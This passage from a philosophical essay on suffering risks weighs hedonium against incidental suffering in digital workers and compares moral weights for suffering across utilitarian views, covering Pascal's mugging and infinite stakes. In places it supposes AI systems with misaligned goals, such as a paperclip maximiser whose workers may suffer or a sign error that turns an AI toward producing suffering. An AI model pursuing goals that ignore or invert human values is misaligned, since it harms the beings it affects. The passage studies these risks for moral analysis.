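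This robot's life is still slightly good on average, because its best day is unusually good. A robot that brought home 10, 12 or 13 pieces would have a median of 12 and receive −2, 0 or +1, which averages −0.33. If the model is right, workers are happy in jobs with occasional triumphs and unhappy in jobs with occasional disasters. The result also depends on how many resources strong feelings use. If doubling a reward or punishment quadruples the resources it uses, the zero point that uses the least is the mean, and the good and bad days cancel out exactly.

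The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that enjoyment and suffering both take energy in animals, which would explain why we feel fairly neutral most of the time. But a computer can store a reward of +13 as easily as a punishment of −1, so the designer of a digital mind would save no resources by using punishment instead of reward.

Such a designer might be able to avoid pain altogether. Sotala and Gloor mention the philosopher David Pearce's idea of minds that run on "gradients of bliss". Bad news would make these minds less happy, but never unhappy.

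Adding 100 to every reward wouldn't achieve this. If an injured robot still screams and begs for help, it's hard to believe a bigger number in its memory has made the injury pleasant. The designer would have to change how the robot works, and the obvious changes have drawbacks. A robot that enjoys narrow escapes will go looking for danger, and one that enjoys feeling safe might ignore an injury it already has.

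Some reduction in suffering must be possible, though. Cheerful people can do the same jobs as gloomy people, and a teacher can get a class through an exam by making lessons fun or by threatening to fail everyone. Some systems will probably always need to respond urgently to damage, and some of those responses may resemble pain, but most work doesn't involve that kind of emergency.

We also don't know which feelings make the best workers. Sotala and Gloor contrast Bostrom's worry that anxious or unhappy minds might be more productive with Robin Hanson's expectation that emulated workers would generally be happy. Experiments on learning don't settle the question. Rats and people learn some simple two-way choices faster from punishment than from reward, perhaps because learning that one answer is wrong also shows that the other is right, but a study with four possible answers found no difference.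 In Bradley and Saad's story, Emma does much of her office work best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday.

### How much the side effects could weigh

Shulman argued in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* that computation built for other tasks would matter orders of magnitude less than hedonium or dolorium. This is plausible per joule, but a civilisation might use far more joules on other tasks, so we need to compare totals.

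Let f be the net suffering that ordinary computation produces per joule, as a fraction of D. Let s be the share of its energy that a civilisation spends on hedonium, and suppose that it spends the rest on ordinary computation. For each joule that it uses,

net pleasure = s × H − (1 − s) × f × D

If H equals D, hedonium outweighs the incidental suffering when s is greater than (1 − s) × f. When s and f are both small, this practically means that s must be greater than f.

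Suppose that f is 0.0001 and s is 0.01. Ordinary computation is then one ten-thousandth as intense as dolorium, and the civilisation spends 1% of its energy on hedonium. Pleasure outweighs incidental suffering by about 100 to 1. If f is instead 0.01 and s is 0.0001, suffering outweighs pleasure by about 100 to 1.

Nobody has measured f, but we can estimate it by multiplying three guesses. If 1% of ordinary computation takes place in minds that can feel, these minds suffer 10% of the time and otherwise feel neutral, and their suffering is a tenth as intense per joule as dolorium's, then f is 0.0001. If the figures are instead 10%, 50% and a fifth, f is 0.01. None of these guesses is absurd, but the second set gives a hundred times as much suffering as the first.

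This matters for Shulman's claim that weak benevolence could be enough. In the mildly kind civilisation, hedonium outweighed dolorium by 0.09% of the maximum. If f is 0.0001, side effects reduce that gain only slightly, to 0.08%. If f is 0.01, they turn it into a loss of 0.9%.

So ordinary computation can be orders of magnitude less important per joule and still determine whether the future is good. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* considers the related claim that the best uses of resources are orders of magnitude better than most others. It argues that this claim is not enough reason to think that likely futures are either extremely good or comparatively worthless.

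The share that goes to hedonium could also be very small. Hedonic Treader, the commenter who raised the problem of threats, pointed out that hedonium doesn't help its makers spread. If civilisations compete for space, those that use their energy to reproduce will displace those that use it to create bliss. The same pressure would limit dolorium, except where it was useful for extortion. Nearly all pleasure and pain would then come from ordinary computation.

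Shulman's view is more plausible for some other kinds of incidental suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that people might spread wild animals to other planets. If each of the 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster had a planet with as much animal life as Earth, there would be about ten trillion times as much animal suffering as there is now. But all the animals and microbes on those planets would use less than a trillionth of the stars' energy. If H equals D, using a trillionth of the stars' energy for hedonium would outweigh their suffering, however intense it was.

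A favourable total could still include an s-risk. If a single star powered ordinary computation with an f of 0.0001, it would produce at least 1.4 billion times as much suffering per second as all of Earth's nervous systems do now, even if those nervous systems produced suffering as efficiently as dolorium. Within about five months, it would produce more suffering than Earth would have produced over the past 600 million years at today's rate.

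Vinding's optimised futures give reasons to expect both lower and higher values of f. Civilisations at the limits of technology would try to waste as little energy as possible, so if feelings contribute nothing to a task, they would probably remove them, and f would fall towards zero. But if the most efficient worker is one that can suffer, they might all discover it, and suffering workers would become standard. Vinding expects these civilisations to arrive at similar hardware and thinks, with less confidence, that their algorithms might converge too.

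The quantities f and s are also not independent. People kind enough to make hedonium for strangers would probably spend something on keeping their workers comfortable, so a high s is likely to go with a low f. The classical utilitarian machine in a hurry to colonise space is an exception, but its suffering robots would presumably do their work early on, and the hedonium could then last for billions of years.

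Wellbeing is not part of a paperclip maximiser's goal, so it uses no resources for hedonium and s is zero. Its universe is then worse than an empty one if f is positive, meaning that its workers suffer on the whole. But f is negative if the workers enjoy their lives on the whole. In the chocolate and coal model, the sign of f could depend on whether making paperclips involves occasional triumphs or occasional disasters.

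## What the probabilities and stakes imply

A hell can be much less likely than a utopia and still determine whether the future is worth having. This depends on how bad suffering is compared with how good happiness is, and on whether it makes sense to act on very small probabilities.

### The break-even point

Let w be the moral weight of one unit of suffering against one unit of happiness. If w is 10, it takes ten units of happiness to make up for one of suffering. Suppose that a utopia would contain B units of happiness and a hell S units of suffering, and that extinction counts as zero. The expected value is then

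P(utopia) × B − w × P(hell) × S

If the two outcomes are equally large, this is positive only when

P(utopia) / P(hell) > w

In the invented figures used to test the symmetry claim, bliss was 90 times as likely as suffering. In one version, bliss had a 9% chance and suffering a 0.1% chance. If each outcome has a size of 1 and suffering is multiplied by a weight w of 10, the expected value is 0.09 − 0.01 = +0.08. If w is 100, it is 0.09 − 0.1 = −0.01.

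If both chances were a hundred times smaller, the results would be +0.0008 and −0.0001. Doubting that any powerful AI will care about experience is therefore a reason to think the gamble matters less, but not a reason to think a bad gamble is good.

The relative sizes of the hell and the utopia matter as much as the weight w. A hell that used a thousandth of the utopia's resources would outweigh the utopia only if w were above 90,000.

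A negative expected value also doesn't mean that the best response is to give up on the future. With w at 100, halving the chance of hell changes the expected value from −0.01 to +0.04. Raising the chance of utopia by five percentage points would do as much good. With w at 10, raising it by half a point would do as much good as halving the chance of hell. People who disagree about w can therefore disagree about what to work on even if they agree about every probability.

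### What the weight measures

The weight is a moral judgement, whereas H and D are meant to be facts about how much feeling a joule can produce, but in practice the judgement and the facts are hard to separate. In *Negative-leaning utilitarianism as classical utilitarianism*, Tomasik (2013) described himself as a classical utilitarian who sets the exchange rate between pleasure and pain differently from most. One person might think burning alive is a hundred times as intense as the greatest joy, and give neither feeling extra weight. Another might think they are equally intense, but give the burning a hundred times the weight. The two would make the same choices.

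The odds at which hedonium and dolorium break even depend only on the product of w and D/H. If D is ten times H and w is 10, bliss has to be 100 times as likely as agony to break even. Setting both D and w high because torture is horrifying counts the same reason twice.

Avoiding this requires a measure of intensity that doesn't already include how much the feeling matters. In *Is my suffering focus a bias based on unfamiliarity with superhappiness?*, Tomasik suggests asking people to rate their experiences, measuring brain activity, or studying the trade-offs animals make. Trade-offs seem the least suitable, since an animal's choices already reflect how much it cares about each feeling.

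The main positions differ in the weight they give suffering. Classical utilitarians count equal amounts of pleasure and pain equally. Weak negative utilitarians think that happiness counts but suffering counts for more. Others think that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. With a 9% chance of utopia and a 0.1% chance of hell, their verdicts are:

| Position | w | Expected value |
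|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism | 1 | +0.089 |
| MacAskill's personal estimate | 4 to 10 | +0.086 to +0.08 |
| Weak negative utilitarianism, moderate weight | 100 | −0.01 |
| Weak negative utilitarianism, heavy weight | 1,000 | −0.91 |
| No happiness offsets extreme suffering | No finite number | Negative at any ratio |

### Equal weights

Classical utilitarians think a pleasure is as good as an equally strong pain is bad. So if utopia and hell would be equal in size, they would expect optimising for conscious states to do more good than harm as long as they believe utopia is more likely than hell.

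The main objection is that this permits torture for trivial benefits. Vinding gives an example in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson’s “Against Negative Utilitarianism”*. Suppose a "micro pleasure" is as pleasant as a pinprick is painful. In one world, everyone has a century of neutral experience followed by a pinprick. In the other, one person endures a century of torture, while everyone else has 50 years of tiny pains, 50 years of equally tiny pleasures, and then two more micro pleasures.

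Everyone except the victim is better off by three micro pleasures in the second world. If a century of torture is as bad as a trillion pinpricks, about 333 billion other people are enough to make the second world better overall. That is a tiny population for a cosmic utopia, since Bostrom's cautious estimate for the Virgo Supercluster was 10²³ people.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, whom Vinding quotes, replies that if the micro pleasures match the pinpricks, each of these people should think the pleasures outweigh the pains. Anyone who doesn't feel this may be imagining pleasures that are too weak. Vinding answers that this assumes what a classical utilitarian needs to show. It also doesn't address the suffering of the person on the rack.

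A better reply is that the example is an objection to adding small things together, not to equal weighting. Any view that adds up small pains will allow torturing one person to spare enough other people a pinprick, even if it gives pleasure no value. Many people who give suffering extra weight also add small things together.

### Extra weight for suffering

Tomasik's case for giving suffering a higher weight begins with mild experiences. It seems wrong to him to give Bob a minute's headache so that Alice can enjoy an extra ice cream she doesn't crave, but not wrong to give Bob the headache to spare Alice two minutes of the same pain. He does give happiness some weight, and would accept one stubbed toe so that two people could have another week of a joyful honeymoon.

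His weight rises steeply with intensity. For mild feelings, he thinks about a hundred people's pleasure can outweigh one person's pain. For a minute of burning alive, he is unsure whether it would take billions of years of happiness or whether no amount would be enough. A billion years contains about 500 trillion minutes, so w would be at least 500 trillion for equally intense feelings. By his standards, a weight chosen for mild pains such as headaches may therefore be far too low for dolorium.

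Tomasik finds it plausible that space colonisation would produce 10 or perhaps 100 times as much happiness as suffering. Given the much greater weight he places on suffering, the distant future is bad in expectation even though he expects it to be mostly happy.

Shulman suspects that anyone who had felt extreme pleasure would give less extra weight to suffering over pleasure. Tomasik concedes that his horror of torture probably comes from how his brain happens to work, and that feeling extreme happiness might change his mind. But he doesn't see why he should want that change. If someone made him feel an intense desire for paperclips, he might keep some of that desire afterwards, but this wouldn't show that paperclips matter. He adds that evolution also explains why people value novelty, yet most people who learn this don't decide to fill the universe with copies of a single blissful moment.

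This is a good defence for someone who thinks, as Tomasik does, that moral values are arbitrary and that people may keep the ones they have. It helps less for anyone who believes that w has a correct value. They should be troubled if their estimate depends on which extremes they can imagine.

Surveys don't supply a reliable figure either. In a 2022 survey by Caviola and others, which Vinding cites, people thought on average that a population is better than no population only if it has at least three happy people for each unhappy one. When a pilot study asked about pressing a button to create a new world, the median answer was a hundred. At a ratio of 90, the change in wording would reverse the answer. The intensity of the feelings had less effect. For each person in the worst imaginable suffering, people wanted about 2.6 in the greatest imaginable bliss, or about 4.6 who were barely happy.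 Those ratios are so close that it's hard to believe people had pictured either extreme.

Answers to a more personal question were more negative. In Tomasik's informal survey of 99 people, about 45% said they would not accept a minute of intense suffering in exchange for any number of extra happy years.

### Worse but less likely

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* calls it intuitively plausible that the worst feasible future is much worse than the best is good. Its co-author MacAskill nevertheless thinks work to make good futures better is probably more valuable than work on s-risks. In draft work that allows for uncertainty about which moral view is right, he estimates that bads deserve roughly 4 to 10 times as much weight as goods. He also expects people to create bads less often than they miss chances to create goods, and thinks s-risks are hard to reduce.

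At a ratio of 90, even the top of his range leaves a comfortable margin. But he doesn't expect the goods to come close to their maximum. According to Forethought, in 2022 he put the expected value of the future, if we survive, at less than 1% of what it could be. He later raised this to about 10% and then settled on 5 to 10%. If these figures covered only the goods, then with w at 10, a 1% chance of a hell as large as the best possible utopia would at least cancel those goods.

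The estimate of 4 to 10 also depends on how one averages conflicting moral views. Forethought gives an example with three utilitarian views, under all of which extinction scores 0 and the best feasible future scores 1. The worst feasible future scores −1 under two of them and −10,000 under the third, which limits how good a future can be but not how bad. If each view gets a third of the credence, the worst future's average score is about −3,334. Even if the third view got only 1%, the average would be about −101, which is enough to make the balance negative at a ratio of 90.

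Forethought rejects this way of averaging because the scores depend on the size of the universe. Astronomers began to learn around the 1920s that the reachable universe is more than a billion times larger than people had thought. Under this method, anyone who learned this should have cut the weight they gave the view with no ceiling to less than a billionth of its previous value, which seems absurd.

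Other methods can lead to very different conclusions. Forethought compares a cautious plan, with a 5% chance of eutopia, a 90% chance of a modest utopia and a 5% chance of extinction, with an ambitious one, with a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. When all the views share the same scores for extinction and the best future, the ambitious plan is far worse than extinction. When the method adjusts the scales so that no view has higher stakes in general, the plans are nearly equal. When it compares the views in pairs, using judgements they share, the ambitious plan is far better. MacAskill's range is a reasonable guess, but someone who shares his uncertainty about morality could calculate a very different one.

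### When no happiness is enough

On some views, w has no finite value for the worst suffering. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) derives one such view from principles that many people would accept. On this view, there could be a life so terrible that adding it to the world makes things worse, however many wonderful lives are added with it. Mogensen doesn't endorse it, but he shows how hard it is to avoid.

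The argument depends on three assumptions: we can rank any two populations; if population A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C; and people unaffected by a choice make no difference to the ranking.

Mogensen then adds two claims about bad lives. One is that a large enough number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of drab lives that are almost but not quite worth living. The other is that enough drab lives can outweigh any population of good ones. The rest follows in a few steps:

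1. Suppose that one tortured life were no worse than some number of drab lives, such as a million.
2. Then ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten billion times a million drab lives. But they are worse than any number of drab lives, so the supposition is false.
3. A single tortured life is therefore worse than any number of drab lives.
4. For any population of good lives, some number of drab lives would outweigh it.
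5. Since one tortured life is worse than that number of drab lives, it outweighs the good lives too.

Mogensen thinks the most serious problem with the view is that it makes extinction look desirable, because someone in the future will almost certainly have a life miserable enough to cross its threshold. A defender can set the threshold at a depth of misery that may never occur, or say that the view concerns only which outcomes are better and not what anyone ought to do. Neither reply is very reassuring if a machine might build dolorium, matter optimised for suffering.

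Giving up the assumption that we can rank any two populations doesn't help much. The argument then shows only that some number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, outweighs any amount of happiness. Mogensen cites a conservative estimate of 10²⁸ future people. To expect fewer than ten billion tortured lives among them, we would have to put each person's chance of living such a life below 1 in 10¹⁸.

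Rejecting one of the claims about bad lives is more promising. Classical utilitarians reject the claim about torture, since they think enough slightly bad lives would be worse than ten billion tortured ones. Someone who finds this repugnant could instead say that some lives are so good that no number of drab ones can outweigh them. Mogensen describes a theory that scores each life separately for deep goods, such as autonomy and meaning, and for trivial ones. It compares the trivial totals only when the deep totals tie. A hedonium mind would presumably have no autonomy, so its pleasure might not count as a deep good.

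In Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city's happiness depends on the misery of one child, and some citizens walk away when they find out. Mogensen thinks that readers sympathise with them because the city wrongs the child by using her, rather than because nothing can offset torture. When he imagines the child in a distant country, with the city's happiness independent of her suffering, he no longer feels that the happiness isn't worth having.

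Strong negative utilitarianism goes further and gives happiness no value at all. The most common objection is that it would require anyone who could kill everyone to do so. Knutsson (2019) examines this objection in *The world destruction argument* and observes that the people who raise it often hold another form of consequentialism. Classical utilitarianism, for example, would require killing everyone if this were the only way to turn the galaxy into hedonium.

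In *Against negative utilitarianism*, Gustafsson (2022) accepts that many of the familiar objections to negative utilitarianism have counterparts for classical utilitarianism, and looks for one that doesn't. He imagines a choice between a world where everyone has a century of pure bliss followed by a pinprick, and a world where one person endures a century of torture while everyone else feels nothing good or bad. If the population is large enough, the pinpricks add up to more pain than the torture, so a negative utilitarian has to choose the world with the torture. Yet nearly everyone would prefer to live in the blissful world, which contains no torture.

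Vinding replies that this affects only views on which enough pinpricks can be as bad as torture. A view that gives absolute priority to extreme suffering would favour the blissful world. Gustafsson gives a second example against that view. In one world, everyone has a century of bliss, after which one person feels the briefest and mildest pain that counts as severe. In the other, everyone has a century of pain just below that level. That view would favour the century of pain.

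Vinding offers two responses. One is to put the threshold between discomfort and real pain, which makes the result easier to accept. The other is to say that extreme suffering outweighs any number of mild pains although no sharp threshold separates them. This second response is hard to maintain. Suppose that pain comes in a hundred grades, and that a million pains of each grade are at least as bad as one pain of the next grade up. Then 10⁵⁹⁴ of the mildest pains are at least as bad as one of the worst. To avoid this conclusion, a defender has to say that somewhere along the scale it becomes unclear whether any number of pains of one grade would be at least as bad as one pain of the next.

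These objections make it reasonable to doubt that w is infinite, but they don't show that it is as low as 90. Someone can reject Mogensen's conclusion and Gustafsson's torture world and still think that a minute of agony outweighs a century of joy.

### Adding goods and bads together or separately

So far, we have assumed that each extra unit of happiness adds as much value as the one before. Some views instead limit how much good humanity can add to the universe. On these views, it matters whether goods and bads are combined before or after the limit is applied.

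Let g be the amount of good and b the amount of bad. Suppose that g units of good are worth g/(1 + g), which can never reach 1, while each unit of bad simply subtracts 1. Forethought describes a choice between a future with 10 units of good and 1 of bad, and a future with 5 units of good and no bad. With this formula, the values are:

| Method | 10 good, 1 bad | 5 good, 0 bad |
|---|---|---|
| Value the goods and bads separately, then add | 0.91 − 1 = −0.09 | 0.83 |
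| Subtract the bads first, then value what is left | 9/10 = 0.90 | 0.83 |

The separate method ranks the smaller, purer future higher, and the joint method ranks the larger one higher. Under the separate method, an eleventh unit of good would add only about 1/132, so a unit of bad would then weigh 132 times as much as a unit of good. A person who began by counting happiness and suffering equally could end up weighting suffering more than 90 times as heavily, only because the world had become so happy. This is how one star's worth of suffering can spoil a future with 10²² happy stars.

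Forethought finds it more natural to count happiness and suffering separately, because counting them jointly has a strange consequence. If a future contained a million galaxies of suffering and just enough galaxies of happiness to cancel them out, joint counting would rate it no better than extinction. Adding one pleasant society around a single star could then move its rating to mostly great.

The choice makes no difference to a classical utilitarian who accepts no ceiling, since g − b is the same either way. It also doesn't affect a gamble between a pure utopia and a pure hell, because neither future mixes goods with bads. The value of that gamble depends on whether badness has a floor. With the formula above, a 9% chance of utopia is worth at most 0.09, so a 0.1% chance of a hell with more than 90 units of suffering makes the gamble bad. Forethought considers any meaningful floor implausible,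 because a world near the floor could get vastly worse and the loss would hardly count.

### Pascal's mugging

One reason for a ceiling is that views without one can seem fanatical. Forethought describes a choice between a guaranteed utopia in our solar system and a 0.001% chance of a near-best future for the whole reachable universe, with extinction otherwise. If value is proportional to resources, the gamble is much better. The reachable universe has about 10²² stars, so even a chance of one in a billion billion would be worth more than the guarantee.

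Pascal's mugging takes this reasoning to an extreme. A stranger asks you for $5 and threatens to use magical powers to torture 10³⁰ people if you refuse. You put the chance that he is telling the truth at 1 in 10²⁰. The expected number of victims is then ten billion, so it seems you should pay. If you lower the probability, he can name a larger number. Almost everyone agrees you should keep your money, but it is hard to say exactly where the calculation goes wrong.

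Raveh asked how worrying about an AI that tortures people is any different, and remarked that we can't rule out God either. This brings to mind Pascal's wager, in which even a small chance of heaven or hell is supposed to outweigh every earthly concern. A common reply is that we can imagine many gods with opposite demands, and one who punishes unbelief may be no more likely than one who punishes insincere belief.

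The same reply partly applies to the threat of an AI hell. If nearly aligning an AI is more dangerous than failing completely, alignment work could make hell more or less likely, depending on how far it gets. But we can study how a machine's goals go wrong and test by experiment whether a particular precaution works, which nobody can do for the mugger's powers or for rival gods.

### Whether one in a million is too small

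In the 2020 forum discussion of sign errors, the sceptic said that if a man claiming to be God threatened to torture an enormous number of people unless he was paid, he would put the chance that the man was telling the truth at about one in a million, and still wouldn't pay. He didn't go lower because he doubted he could make a million similar statements and be wrong only once. The original poster thought one in a million was far too high for the man's claim, but not at all negligible for a sign error.

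Another participant suggested that the mugger is a misleading comparison. People refuse to pay a mugger partly because giving in to threats invites more of them, whereas acting on the risk of a programming error doesn't make the error more likely. The sceptic answered that he would also ignore a tiny chance of heaven or hell when nobody was trying to exploit him.

A one-in-a-million risk can still justify precautions. The chance of dying on a ten-mile drive is lower than that, and people still wear seat belts. But the driving figure is based on records of millions of journeys. A probability that someone chooses because smaller numbers make them uncomfortable mostly reflects that discomfort, and multiplying it by an astronomical number of victims doesn't make it more informative. The participant who defended one in a million for sign errors could at least cite the GPT-2 bug, though that was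 weak evidence about anything as bad as hell.

*A response to Matthews on AI Risk* answers a similar charge against people who hope to save the future from AI. Matthews had argued that nobody can tell whether their chance of success is around 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻⁵⁰. The response argues that someone so uncertain should guess closer to 50%, and that Matthews mistook deep uncertainty for deep scepticism. It quotes Wiblin, who argued that the case for reducing existential risk doesn't depend on Pascal's mugging if the prospects of success are decent.

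The reply is right that ignorance doesn't justify a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. But it doesn't justify 50% for every outcome either, since utopia, hell, extinction and a world of paperclips can't each have a 50% chance. The reply works better for a broad question, such as whether research can make AI safer, than for a detailed scenario in which a machine fills the galaxy with suffering.

Some people ignore probabilities below a cut-off, which is awkward for the symmetry claim. Suppose that bliss has a chance of 9 in 10,000 and agony 1 in 100,000, as in the version where an AI is very unlikely to care about experience. Someone who ignores anything below 1 in 10,000 can consistently hope for the bliss and dismiss the agony. But a cut-off has a weakness, because what falls below it depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If agony could come about in twenty different ways, each with a chance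 of 1 in 100,000, this person might ignore every one of them, although together they have a chance of about 1 in 5,000.

### Infinite stakes

If the suffering might be infinite, as Question Mark suggests, any positive probability of it gives an infinite expected loss. A precaution that cut the chance from one half to one in a trillion would leave that expected loss unchanged. If infinite happiness is also possible, the expected value becomes infinity minus infinity, which is undefined, and it no longer matters that bliss is 90 times as likely.

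A view on which no amount of happiness can offset torture has a similar problem, even when the stakes are finite. If one tortured life outweighs any number of happy ones, a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of one more tortured life might outweigh a certain utopia. Mogensen sets aside the general problem of how to apply such views to risk, and philosophers have proposed ways to handle it. But someone who adopts this view because torture is so bad may find that they have to give in to anyone who threatens to torture one person, however improbable the threat.

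Capping the value of happiness keeps promises of heaven from dominating people's decisions, but threats of hell can still dominate them unless badness is also capped, which raises Forethought's objection again. Ignoring tiny probabilities protects against both, but the cut-off seems arbitrary. All of these remedies have serious problems, so it is safer not to base the case for preventing cosmic suffering on infinite stakes.

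### Whether symmetry answers the charge

Question Mark answered Raveh with the symmetry claim but didn't explain how the concern about torture differs from a mugging. This doesn't answer the objection. Even if the same objection applies to Raveh's own position, that doesn't make the concern about torture more credible.

The argument does have some force against people who devote everything to a small chance of a cosmic utopia but dismiss the fear of a cosmic hell as a Pascal's mugging. They are also multiplying a small probability by an outcome spanning 10²² stars. If the size of the possible gain makes up for its low probability, they need a reason why the size of the possible loss doesn't do the same. They could say that utopia is much more likely, or that the evidence for it is better. These may be good reasons, but a general objection to tiny probabilities would count against their own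 hopes as well.

Raveh wasn't inconsistent in this way, since he found it implausible that either outcome would happen by accident. The claim also isn't a problem for people with more modest hopes, such as someone who works on AI safety because they think there is a 5% chance that AI will kill their children. Their reasoning doesn't depend on tiny probabilities or distant galaxies.

Fear of torture can also be justified without assuming victims across galaxies. If its probability is one in a million, a disputed figure, and the victims would be only the eight billion people alive today, the expected number of victims is 8,000. That is easily enough to justify spending an extra hour checking the code or adding a button that lets anyone stop the training, but not enough to justify abandoning every other cause. Justifying that would require either a larger probability or a good reason to trust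 calculations based on cosmic stakes.
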